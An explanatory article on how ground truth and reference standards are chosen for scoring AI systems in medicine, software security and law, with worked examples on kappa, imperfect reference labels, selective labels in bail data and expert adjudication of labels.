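# What counts as verifiable ground truth for AI decisions in medicine, security and law, and how systems expose it

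## Ground truth, accuracy and verifiability

In machine learning, ground truth is the answer that developers and evaluators treat as correct when they train or score a system. A system counts as accurate when its outputs match that answer often enough. Hospitals, security teams and lawyers look at accuracy scores when they choose AI tools, and every score depends on someone's decision about where the correct answers come from.

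When an AI system grades a knee X-ray for arthritis, a second radiologist could check the grade by reading the same film, a surgeon could look at the cartilage, or a doctor could wait and see whether the knee gets worse. These checks may disagree. When another system rates a newly found software flaw as critical, an analyst's published score or an attack the following month might confirm the rating. The rating may still be right if nobody attacks the flaw, since everyone may have patched it in time. When a legal AI system predicts how a court would rule in a dispute, the prediction can be checked against the court's judgment, but many disputes end in a settlement and leave no ruling to compare it with.

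Published accuracy figures for reading knee X-rays change with the reference labels used. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who read X-rays without AI help scored 60.4% against the labels that came with the images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection, and 78.4% against an independent radiologist reference. Part of the increase comes from a change in the set of images, since the second comparison kept only 27 of the original 50 and 78% of those fell into one class. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for the class mix by averaging the scores on positive and negative images, still rose from 0.604 to 0.764.

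MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes 11 months of observation at a leading health care organisation where managers piloted five AI tools. All five came with promises of impressive performance, but several did extremely poorly. The article advises managers to look beyond the headline score and find out what ground truth the developers used.

### The terms

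Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, trace the term "ground truth" to meteorology, where it meant what an observer saw on the ground as opposed to what an instrument sensed from a distance. They want authors in medical imaging to write "reference standard" instead, because "ground truth" suggests absolute knowledge where the label may be uncertain. They also advise against "gold standard", a term from monetary economics.

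"Ground truth" and "reference standard" are both useful terms if they name different things. A reference standard is the procedure that produces the answer, such as a biopsy, a panel of readers or a final judgment. Ground truth is the answer itself, and a label is that answer attached to one case in a dataset. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. Police records of rearrest, for example, often stand in for reoffending, although some people reoffend without being caught.

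### Where the reference comes from

References in the three fields come from five places.

| Kind of reference | Medicine | Security | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Biopsy or laboratory value | Trial of the attack on a test machine | Blood-alcohol reading in a driving case |
| Later outcome | Recovery, relapse or death | Real attack that uses the flaw | New arrest after release |
| Expert agreement | Panel of radiologists | Analysts' joint severity rating | Lawyers' shared reading of a clause |
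| Official decision | Entry in a cancer registry | Score in a public vulnerability database | Final judgment |
| Written source | Clinical guideline | Vendor's security advisory | Statute or reported case |

None of these sources of ground truth is fully reliable. A test machine may differ from the live one. Outcomes arrive late and are affected by what people did in the meantime. Experts can share a bad habit, higher courts can reverse judgments, and guidelines go out of date.

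A disease can have several competing reference standards. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares those for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Scans detect ovarian cysts and deep disease well but miss much of the superficial kind. Surgeons find more overall, but they can overlook transparent lesions and those under adhesions. They also operate mainly on patients in whom they already suspect the disease, which creates what statisticians call selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases get an answer at all. Histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, is impossible if the surgeon burns the lesion away. Improvement after treatment is a weak proxy for a correct diagnosis because symptoms correspond poorly to the severity of the disease. Deslandes and colleagues conclude that endometriosis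 no longer has one clear gold standard. Their suggestions include labels that combine several kinds of evidence, and separate tools that each learn from only one kind.

Expert agreement raises a subtler difficulty because the experts may be applying a standard that nobody has fully written down. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) uses the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The World Health Organisation's criteria require at least 10% clonal plasma cells for the diagnosis, but experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells to count. Settling such a cell by majority vote gives it a definite label and removes the record of the disagreement. Gitau argues that 94% accuracy against these labels is a real finding about agreement with a professional consensus, but does not mean that the outputs match clinical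 reality 94% of the time.

Whether a reference standard is adequate depends on what the developer claims. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes three properties. Independence means that whoever set the label worked without the image that the AI receives. Accuracy is how closely the label matches the disease. Construct validity is whether the label describes what the developer claims to detect. A reader who judges a CT scan of the jaw without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent reference, but that kind of scan is itself only 89 to 91% sensitive when compared with tissue. Expert marks on the X-ray itself are an adequate reference for a tool that claims to find the dark areas experts see on X-rays, but a poor one for a tool that claims to find the disease.

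### Measuring accuracy and agreement

In studies of diagnostic tests, the index test is the tool under evaluation, and the target condition is the disease or state it should detect. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test clears. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the condition.

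*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented study of 200 patients, 40 of whom have lung cancer. The CT scan is positive for 28 of the 40, so sensitivity is 70%. It is negative for 144 of the 160 others, so specificity is 90%. The other 16 are false alarms, so 28 of the 44 positive scans are correct, a precision of about 64%. Although every patient's true condition is known, these figures still depend on how the researchers handle awkward cases, such as patients who cough during the scan. If they count all of those scans as positive, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity drops to 69%.

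Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, can hide a complete failure on a rare condition. Gitau notes that plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a smear when doctors first assess a patient. If they make up 5%, a system that never reports one is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

When there is no better reference than people's opinions, researchers measure how well the people agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two readers who guessed would still coincide on some cases. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

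kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists each read 100 scans. Both say "severe" on 20 and "not severe" on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each saying "severe" on 10 of them. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Each radiologist said "severe" on 30 scans, so by chance both would say "severe" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the scans and "not severe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

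Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If the same radiologists agreed on "severe" for only 5 scans and on "not severe" for 75, they would still agree on 80 out of 100, but kappa would fall to about 0.22. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the radiologists are right, since two people who make the same mistakes will agree with each other.

### What a faulty reference does to the score

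Accuracy studies normally treat the reference as free of error and count every disagreement as an error by the system under test.

Of 1,000 patients, 200 truly have severe disease. The reference is one radiologist's reading, which is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The radiologist therefore marks 180 of the 200 as severe and misses 20. Of the other 800, the radiologist clears 720 and wrongly marks 80 as severe.

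| | Radiologist: severe | Radiologist: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly not severe | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A perfect AI would flag exactly the 200 severe patients. These labels mark 260 patients as severe, and only 180 of them are among the AI's flags, so its apparent sensitivity would be 180 out of 260, or 69%. An AI that copies the radiologist, mistakes included, would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity, although its true score on each is 90%. A third AI with the same true scores, but whose mistakes are independent of the radiologist's, would have an apparent sensitivity of 65%, which is 35 points below the copying AI's even though the two are equally good at finding the disease.

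An imperfect reference standard can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two go wrong on the same patients, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The size of the error depends on how common the disease is. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated evaluations in which a language model extracts the labels from radiology reports. With disease in 10% of cases and labels that were 90% specific, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%, because false positive labels were nearly as numerous as real cases. With disease in 90% of cases and labels that were 90% sensitive, its apparent specificity was about 53%.

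Evaluators can sometimes correct for this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews algebraic corrections for cases where earlier studies have established the reference's sensitivity and specificity, and where test and reference err independently among patients with the same true condition. In the example above, let *a* be the number of severe patients the AI flags and *b* the number of other patients it flags. The perfect AI flags 200 people, so *a* + *b* = 200. The radiologist also marked 180 of those people as severe, so 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 180. Solving these equations gives the true values, *a* = 200 and *b* = 0.

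For the copyist, the same method gives the equations *a* + *b* = 260 and 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 260. The solution is *a* = 292.5, which is impossible in a population with 200 severe patients and shows that the errors are not independent. If the errors overlapped less, the result would be wrong but plausible, and some overlap is likely whenever a system has learnt from the same readers who later score it.

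In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) estimates the probability that a fixed AI's decision matches that of a future qualified reader, without claiming to measure truth. Agreement is a narrower quantity than accuracy, but the term correctly describes what the data contain.

### Accuracy and verifiability

Even with an excellent reference, accuracy describes a system's performance over many cases, while a doctor, security analyst or lawyer must judge one. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, its user cannot tell from that figure whether today's output is one of the five errors. Verifiability is how far a person can establish, with reasonable effort, whether a particular output is correct. Accuracy and verifiability do not always go together. A very accurate risk score may give its user nothing to inspect, while a mediocre contract-search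 tool may be easy to correct because it displays the clause it relies on.

Olayinka's data show how much an average can conceal about single cases. Five readers judged 1,144 marked positions on breast-cancer slides, once without algorithmic suggestions and once with them. Their agreement with a separate, fixed AI system was 54.7% both times. Yet among the 5,188 pairs of reader and position with a judgment in both rounds, 19.6% switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. The switches simply cancelled out. (The slides came from five patients, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to others.)

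Showing a system's confidence helps somewhat. Gitau imagines a model that gives a borderline cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell. If the display shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't see that the cell deserves a second look. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Calibration again describes many cases, though, so it can direct a user's attention without settling which type this cell is.

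Checking an individual AI output requires comparing it with a reference, and the choice of reference matters. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a protocol for teaching chemistry students to test AI judgment, separates documentary from empirical verification. In documentary verification, students check whether a paper the AI cites exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. In empirical verification, they compare the AI's evaluation of a laboratory result with verified measurements and with constraints such as the conservation of mass.

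Her pilot covered only six conversations with the free version of ChatGPT, and she coded them herself. A neutral request exposed three of five planted errors, and a follow-up exposed the other two. In one of those two, ChatGPT identified a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that had depended on it, and only a calculation by hand revealed this.

A statement can match its source and still be wrong, or be correct without a source. An AI may faithfully quote a treatment guideline that newer trials have overturned, or grade an X-ray correctly with no document to support the grade. Law is unusual because the document itself is often what is in question. The text of a statute settles what the statute says, but not whether a driver was speeding. A link to a source lets the reader check only whether the source supports the statement.

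Verification also depends on who can check the evidence. Shared evidence is material that everyone entitled to examine a decision can open in the same form, such as the scan, the server log or the judgment. A customised view is an answer, or a selection of evidence, that changes with who is asking. Some customising is harmless. A surgeon and a patient may want the same finding in different words, and if both can open the same scan, either can question the wording. But if a landlord and a tenant ask one system about the same lease and each receives the clauses that favour them, each could verify every quotation without learning that the other had seen a different selection.

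## When a correct answer exists, and what fixes it

Seeing the evidence behind an AI output helps people check it only if that evidence can settle the question. A tumour is either present or absent, whatever the scan shows. When a court orders a builder to repay a client, the order itself creates the debt. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come to court if released. An accuracy score means something different in each case.

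### Facts that are hard to observe

Except with some borderline growths, a patient either has a malignant tumour on the day of a scan or doesn't. The cells present that day determine the answer, even if the scan is labelled wrongly. Similarly, a program's instructions determine what it will do on a given machine, even if it does nothing harmful while an analyst watches it on an isolated test machine. Calling the program malicious also requires a judgement about permission, because an IT department and an intruder may use the same remote-control program. An evaluator can make the label firmer by asking what the program does and whether the machine's owner agreed to it.

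Labels for such facts can be wrong, and better evidence can correct them. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random label errors from systematic ones, such as consistent underdiagnosis of one patient group. Systematic errors are harder to notice because a model can learn them, as the AI that copied its radiologist's mistakes did.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that every kind of label can be biased, even physical measurements, since an instrument may work better in some groups than in others. It says dataset makers should record who chose the labels and how they produced them.

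Failing to find something does not show that it is absent. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars in which a crater counted as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the spot before they formed. A cancer dataset has the same weakness if it counts everyone without a biopsy as healthy.

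### Severity grades

A severity grade combines facts with a convention. American cardiology guidelines have classed a reading of 135 over 85 as high blood pressure since 2017, while European guidelines set the threshold at 140 over 90. A better cuff could correct a patient's reading, but it wouldn't determine which threshold to use. That choice depends on research into strokes and side effects, and on a judgment about how many people should take tablets to prevent one stroke.

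The designers of a scale decide what it measures. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public standard for rating software flaws, runs from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9 or more critical. Its base score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much that would harm the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. It does not reflect whether the affected machine runs a ventilator or a lobby screen. Two analysts can therefore agree that a flaw scores 6.5, or "medium", and disagree about whether the hospital should fix it tonight. An AI that outputs 6.5 for that flaw is correct relative to the scale, but the hospital may still have good reason to use a different scale.

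Changing the scale also changes the accuracy figure. Högberg and colleagues mention a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the same pixels were relabelled with five broader classes, a new model reached 92%. The better set depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions. In medicine, merging "moderate" and "severe" can never lower the share of a system's grades that match the labels, but it loses a distinction that matters if doctors treat the two differently.

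### Answers that a court makes correct

When the highest court orders the builder to repay £10,000, the builder owes £10,000, even if a witness lied. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared such final decisions to a scorer's rulings in a game. The players must accept the rulings, but the scorer is still applying a rule and can apply it badly.

A final judgment is therefore conclusive about what the court ordered. It is good but fallible evidence of what happened between the builder and the client. Whether it also shows what the law required has long been disputed. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) briefly reviews the dispute. An evaluator who scores an AI against past judgments takes a side in it, usually without saying so.

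The American legal realists of the early twentieth century argued that judges often can't derive a decision from rules by logic alone, because rules and principles often allow more than one answer. Other influences on the judge then help decide the case. If the realists are right, past judgments are data about what officials do, and an AI that predicts 90% of them is a good forecaster. Where the law allows more than one answer, there is no further legal truth for the AI to get wrong. The evaluator should also expect the correct forecast to depend on who is judging.

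Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this with 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Some models were trained on one judge's rulings, and a general model was trained on rulings from many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 92.85%. The general model reached 82.63%, although it was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. Zambrano takes this as support for realism. But Zambrano deliberately chose an area in which French law gives judges very wide discretion, so the effect may be smaller in tax or traffic cases. The scores also measure how well the models predict rulings, not whether the rulings are correct.

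Hart accepted part of the realists' case. General words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain fringe, which he called open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly bans a family car but may or may not ban roller skates. A judge who lets the car in has made a mistake, but the rule leaves the judge to choose whether to allow skates. An evaluator who follows Hart can mark answers in core cases as right or wrong. In a fringe case, an AI that expected the other ruling made a poor forecast but no legal error. A ruling on skates may bind later courts and so settle the next case, so the evaluator has to check whether an answer came before or after it. The evaluator would also need lawyers to separate core cases from fringe ones, and the lawyers may disagree.

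Ronald Dworkin denied that the law runs out in this way. He held that even a hard case has a right answer, which a judge can in principle find through interpretation. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case in which a man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin considered such principles part of the law. In his view, the right answer follows from the reading that best fits and justifies the statutes and past decisions taken together.

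On Dworkin's view, a past judgment is a fallible attempt at the right answer, much as a radiologist's reading is a fallible attempt to find a tumour, so when an AI and a court disagree, the court may be wrong. A biopsy can check the radiologist's reading, but an evaluator has no comparable test for a court's judgment. The only way to show that the court was wrong is to make a better legal argument, which other lawyers may reject.

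Scholars in the critical legal studies movement described law as a political practice whose outcomes follow existing relations of power. If they are right, an AI that closely matches past judgments has also learnt those relations, and its high score may be a reason for concern. An evaluator who takes this criticism seriously would count matches and also compare how the system treats different groups of litigants.

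Dennis Patterson argues that legal statements are true by virtue of accepted forms of legal argument, such as an appeal to the text of a statute or to precedent. He rejects the idea that they are true because they correspond to some fact outside legal practice. On his view, scoring an AI only on case outcomes ignores what makes its answer true. An AI could correctly predict that a tenant will win merely because the landlord usually loses, and it would get full marks. Patterson's view supports having lawyers grade the argument instead, although they may reward arguments that merely sound familiar.

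Researchers can sometimes avoid this dispute by choosing a question with a recorded answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Critics of their earlier work had objected that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". For this task, the hidden term is the ground truth because the parties wrote it.

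The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations about such deals account for two-thirds of the models' success. They also argue that models could probably recover many terms the parties never wrote down, which is a larger claim because an evaluator has no hidden text to check those predictions against.

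### Decisions that hide the outcome

Steging and Zbiegień point out that a legal dataset is unrepresentative if it leaves out settled disputes, but if it includes them, nobody knows how the court would have ruled. The same is true of appeals that nobody brought. In an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights, they accepted only rulings of its highest chamber as ground truth, so the label was uncertain in every case that had ended in a lower chamber. This uncertainty would remain even if Dworkin were right that the law requires a particular ruling, because we still wouldn't know whether the court would have given it.

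Bail decisions in the United States have the same problem. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. To help the judge, developers train a model on records of who appeared in court in old cases, so that it can predict whether a defendant would fail to appear if released. For defendants who were released, the record shows whether they came to court. Guards bring jailed defendants to court, so their records don't show whether they would have come if released.

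*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were refused bail failed to appear, usually for extreme reasons such as escape or death. The paper treats the label, which records whether a defendant fails to appear when released, as unknown for this group. It does the same for defendants who were set bail but didn't pay it in full, since they usually stay in jail too. The label is usable for defendants who paid and went home, and for those who lost their bail money by missing a hearing.

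These labels are selective because the judge decides which defendants are released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the bail case to explain why this makes models hard to evaluate, since the released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

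*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduced the term "label indeterminacy" for situations where some labels are unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose among the methods of estimating them. Its example is a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can learn whether the patient would have woken.

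Security teams face a similar difficulty when they disrupt a suspected attack. If they see an intruder copying passwords and cut the connection, the log may establish that the login was unauthorised, but it can't show whether the intruder would have gone on to encrypt the company's files. Even if investigators later seize a written plan, it shows only what the intruder meant to do.

### Filling in the missing labels

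Imagine 1,000 defendants, half of whom have missed a court date before. Judges release 400 of the 500 with a clean history, and 20 of those fail to appear. They release 300 of the other 500, and 60 of those fail to appear. The remaining 300 people stay in jail and appear at every hearing. The developers want to know what share of all 1,000 would have failed to appear if the judges had released everyone. Steging and Zbiegień compare five ways of handling the detained defendants, which give these results here:

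| Method | What happens to the 300 detained people | Estimated failure rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded labels | All count as appearing | 8% | They would all have come from home |
| Treat detention as failure | All count as failing to appear | 38% | The judges never detained anyone who would have come |
| Use released people only | They drop out | 11.4% | Released people are like a random sample of everyone |
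| Weight the released people | Released people with the same history stand in for them | 12.5% | The data include everything that affected both release and appearance, and every kind of defendant had some chance of release |
| Copy from similar people | Each gets the outcome of similar released people | About 12.5% if "similar" means the same history | The chosen similarity is the one that matters |

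Judges released 400 of the 500 people with a clean history, so each released person is weighted as 500/400 = 1.25 people. They released 300 of the 500 people in the other group, so each of those is weighted as 500/300, or about 1.67. The 20 failures in the first group therefore count as 25 and the 60 in the second count as 100, for a total of 125 failures per 1,000 people.

No calculation on this data can show whether 12.5% is right, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Perhaps the judges noticed something that nobody recorded, such as a remark about leaving the state, and half of the detained people would have fled if released. The true rate would then be (80 + 150)/1,000, or 23%. Or perhaps the judges noticed nothing useful and the rate really is 12.5%. Either way, the records would show 80 failures among 700 released people and 300 people in jail.

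Without further assumptions, the records show only that the rate lies between 8% and 38%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives only partial answers when evaluating algorithms, unless two assumptions are added to make the answers exact. One is that, among people who look alike in the data, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. The other is overlap, which here means that judges release at least some people of every kind.

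Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers can test for overlap and often find that it fails. If judges detain everyone charged with murder, for example, there are no released murder defendants to give extra weight to. But the data alone can't verify the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced the decisions. Standard corrections often fail even when the data contain every relevant factor, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

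Differences in leniency between judges provide some further evidence, which *The Selective Labels Problem* uses to evaluate models. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. An evaluator can let the model pick ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90. The remaining 80 were all released, so their outcomes are known, and the evaluator can compare their failure rate with that of the strict judge's 80. The method still provides no outcomes for the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

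A good score on the known cases doesn't show that a developer chose the right way to fill in the missing labels. Schoeffer and colleagues had records of 2,676 cardiac arrest patients, of whom 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support. They trained models with ten different treatments of the missing labels, some of which used estimates by a panel of 38 experts. On patients with known outcomes, the models' average scores ranged only from 0.921 to 0.927 on a measure where 1 is perfect. For 323 of the 1,650 patients with missing labels, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less and another put it above 10%. Doctors often use 1% as a threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment.

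*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses how to evaluate such a prediction when the outcome is no longer observable. Experts can estimate what would have happened, but a model's agreement with their estimates shows only that it matches expert opinion.

In the Pennsylvania data, the method of filling in labels changed the predictions more than the choice among three model types. The model trained on the recorded labels scored best on the detained defendants, but only because the test used the same doubtful labels.

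The choice of how to label detained defendants also has legal consequences. Keeping the recorded labels treats court attendance under guard as voluntary. Labeling detention as failure assumes that earlier judges were always right, so a new model may recommend detaining the same kinds of people, and its recommendations may become the next model's training data. A defendant can't easily challenge a filled-in label, because nobody can prove what the defendant would have done if released.

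Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something else that is still useful and that people can observe. For example, a security tool might estimate whether a login is unauthorised and leave people to judge what the intruder will do next.

### Made or found

Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, including those that come from direct measurement. Someone decides what to observe, which instrument to use, what the categories are and who assigns them, and different decisions would have produced different labels for the same task. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset from 1981 with two classes, edible and poisonous. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without recording which ones, which is sensible if the labels are used to decide what to eat but unhelpful if they are used to study toxins.

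They reply to several objections. Experts can't serve as neutral sensors because they disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. More data may improve a model but doesn't undo the choices behind the labels. Documenting those choices takes work, but they consider it necessary. They also want researchers to build several ground truths for one task and report results on each.

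The argument shows that people choose labels and that these choices can change the score, but not that all choices are equally good. Högberg and colleagues themselves accept that some alternatives may be better. A death cap is poisonous whichever class a field guide puts it in. Researchers have also inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test detection systems. Although these labels are constructed, the researchers know exactly where each nodule is. They still have to check whether the artificial nodules look enough like real ones.

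Flaws in how a dataset was constructed can also show up when a model built with it is used. Högberg and colleagues cite public MRI data whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. The model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

The argument applies most fully to severity thresholds, because no one can discover a threshold by measuring more carefully. Even so, a threshold is better for a doctor if it tells apart the patients who benefit from treatment and those who don't. A court can make its answer binding, but a higher court can still find a mistake in it.

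Filled-in bail labels are the hardest to rank because the outcomes that would decide between them never happened. Some are still worse than others. For instance, using only released people treats detention as random, even though judges have reasons for detaining people.

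## Studies of agreement between experts

When nobody can look up the right answer, experts usually label the cases in a dataset. Researchers test these labels by giving the same cases to several experts and comparing their answers. Each expert works without seeing the others' answers or the AI's output, because knowing a colleague's answer may influence their own. The researchers then measure agreement, usually with a kappa statistic, and combine the answers into one label per case.

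For three or more readers, studies often report Fleiss' kappa. When readers use a graded scale, studies can report either unweighted or weighted kappa. Unweighted kappa treats "mild" versus "moderate" and "mild" versus "severe" as equal disagreements, while weighted kappa treats the first as smaller. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between grades. On a five-grade scale, a one-grade difference receives a sixteenth of the maximum penalty and a two-grade difference receives a quarter. Two studies can therefore report very different kappas for readers who behave in the same way.

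### Turning two answers into one label

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) asked five questions about each of 100 multiple myeloma patients from a Munich hospital. Some questions needed a single test result, while others required a doctor to apply formal criteria to documents from several years. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each question independently. If they disagreed, a senior haematologist reviewed their answers and either decided the label or dropped the question.

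| What happened | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two oncologists agreed directly | 326 | 65.2% |
| They disagreed and the haematologist settled the label | 143 | 28.6% |
| They disagreed and the question was left out | 31 | 6.2% |

Most of the disagreements mattered little for treatment. Of the 143 that the haematologist settled, about 56 were between equivalent or interchangeable answers, and 52 were clinically unimportant. Twelve were clinically significant, or 2.6% of the 469 questions that stayed in the study. The oncologists agreed less as the questions became harder. Kappa was 0.69 for simple lookups, 0.60 for questions about the order of events and 0.57 for those requiring formal criteria.

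The haematologist had also drafted the questions, and no second expert reviewed the rulings on disagreements. Moll and colleagues tested an AI system against the final labels, which provides some evidence of the labels' quality. In one run, the system's answers differed from the reference on 115 questions. The haematologist judged that the reference was wrong in 11 of these cases and that both answers were defensible in another 39, so 50 of the 115 apparent errors were not clear errors. A second oncologist independently classified 46 of the 115, with a kappa of 0.67 between the two experts across six categories. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes in the reference that the AI had repeated.

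The same study shows why a disagreement rate is a poor measure of safety. The haematologist classed 57 of the AI's errors and 64 of the oncologists' disagreements as either clinically significant or insignificant. But 33 of the AI's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' disagreements. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers counted the oncologists' disagreements before adjudication but scored the AI against the final labels.

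Other studies settle disagreements by majority vote or let the readers talk until they agree. A vote doesn't account for the reasons behind a minority view. Discussion brings out those reasons, but a senior or more confident reader may sway the others. When a single expert decides, that expert's habits become part of the standard. Studies using any of these three methods usually don't record which cases the readers disagreed on.

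### Dropping the hard cases

Researchers sometimes leave out cases that have no clear answer. This is reasonable if they want to know how a system handles clear cases, but it also makes the experts appear to agree more often than they do. Suppose two doctors read 60 clear scans and 40 borderline ones. They agree on 57 of the clear scans and 22 of the borderline ones, or 79% overall. If the researchers drop the borderline scans, agreement rises to 95%.

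In the knee study from the first section, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, a radiologist and two radiologists in training independently graded 50 knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 for no arthritis to 4 for severe arthritis. Grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. The readers also graded ten extra images, chosen to include more knees with doubtful signs, to keep them from treating every knee as simply healthy or diseased.

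The readers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 on the five grades and rose to 0.38 when the grades were reduced to arthritis or no arthritis. The readers were usually close, with 84% agreement to within one grade. They then discussed the images on which they had disagreed and settled on grade 1 for 23 of the 50. The main analysis left those 23 out, and the kappa for arthritis or no arthritis was 0.52 on the remaining 27. The paper warns against reading 0.52 as the panel's overall reliability, since the analysis excluded the hardest images.

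The panel also changed more than half of the labels that had come with the images:

| Original label | Images | Panel gave grade 0 | Panel gave grade 1 | Panel gave grade 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 25 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Grade 2 or higher | 25 | 0 | 9 | 16 |

Given the kappa of 0.18, the panel's grades are a second opinion on these knees rather than corrections. The researchers had chosen no images with an original grade of 1, so every grade 1 from the panel automatically counted as a change. All five images that crossed from one side of grade 1 to the other moved towards disease, but that could be chance (p = 0.063). The panel also gave higher grades on average than the original readers (1.43 against 1.22), so the two groups may have used different thresholds. The panel's discussion followed no fixed rule, and some images with the same three initial grades received different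 final grades.

Errors by AI systems tend to cluster around the same doubtful grades. Alam, Mahi and colleagues (2026), in *KneeFS-Net*, tested a grading model on 826 knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the 50 images above. The model graded 35% of grade 1 knees as grade 0 and 25% of grade 2 knees as grade 1, but it graded every grade 4 knee correctly. Another radiologist might have agreed with the model's grade in some of these errors at the mild end.

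Alam and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists who had each graded 271 knees at a hospital in Bangladesh. The model's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.77, 0.81 and 0.78 with the individual radiologists, and 0.80 with their consensus. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer who had hired only one of the radiologists would have published a score that depended on which one they hired.

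### Brain scans and acne

Many medical datasets have only one reader, so disagreement between experts can't be measured. *Beyond Performance Metrics* (Schmid, Ospel and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 424 people in Calgary, each rated by one experienced radiologist. The radiologist used the Fazekas scale, which grades bright patches in the white matter from 0 (none) to 3 (most severe). Earlier studies of the scale had found unweighted kappas of about 0.34 to 0.42 between two readers.

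Schmid's team trained models on the single radiologist's ratings, and the models reached average kappas of 0.37 to 0.48 against those ratings, depending on the training method. Schmid and colleagues caution against comparing these kappas directly with those between doctors, even though they appear as high, because the models were trained and tested on the same radiologist's ratings. A second doctor reading the scans would not have had that advantage.

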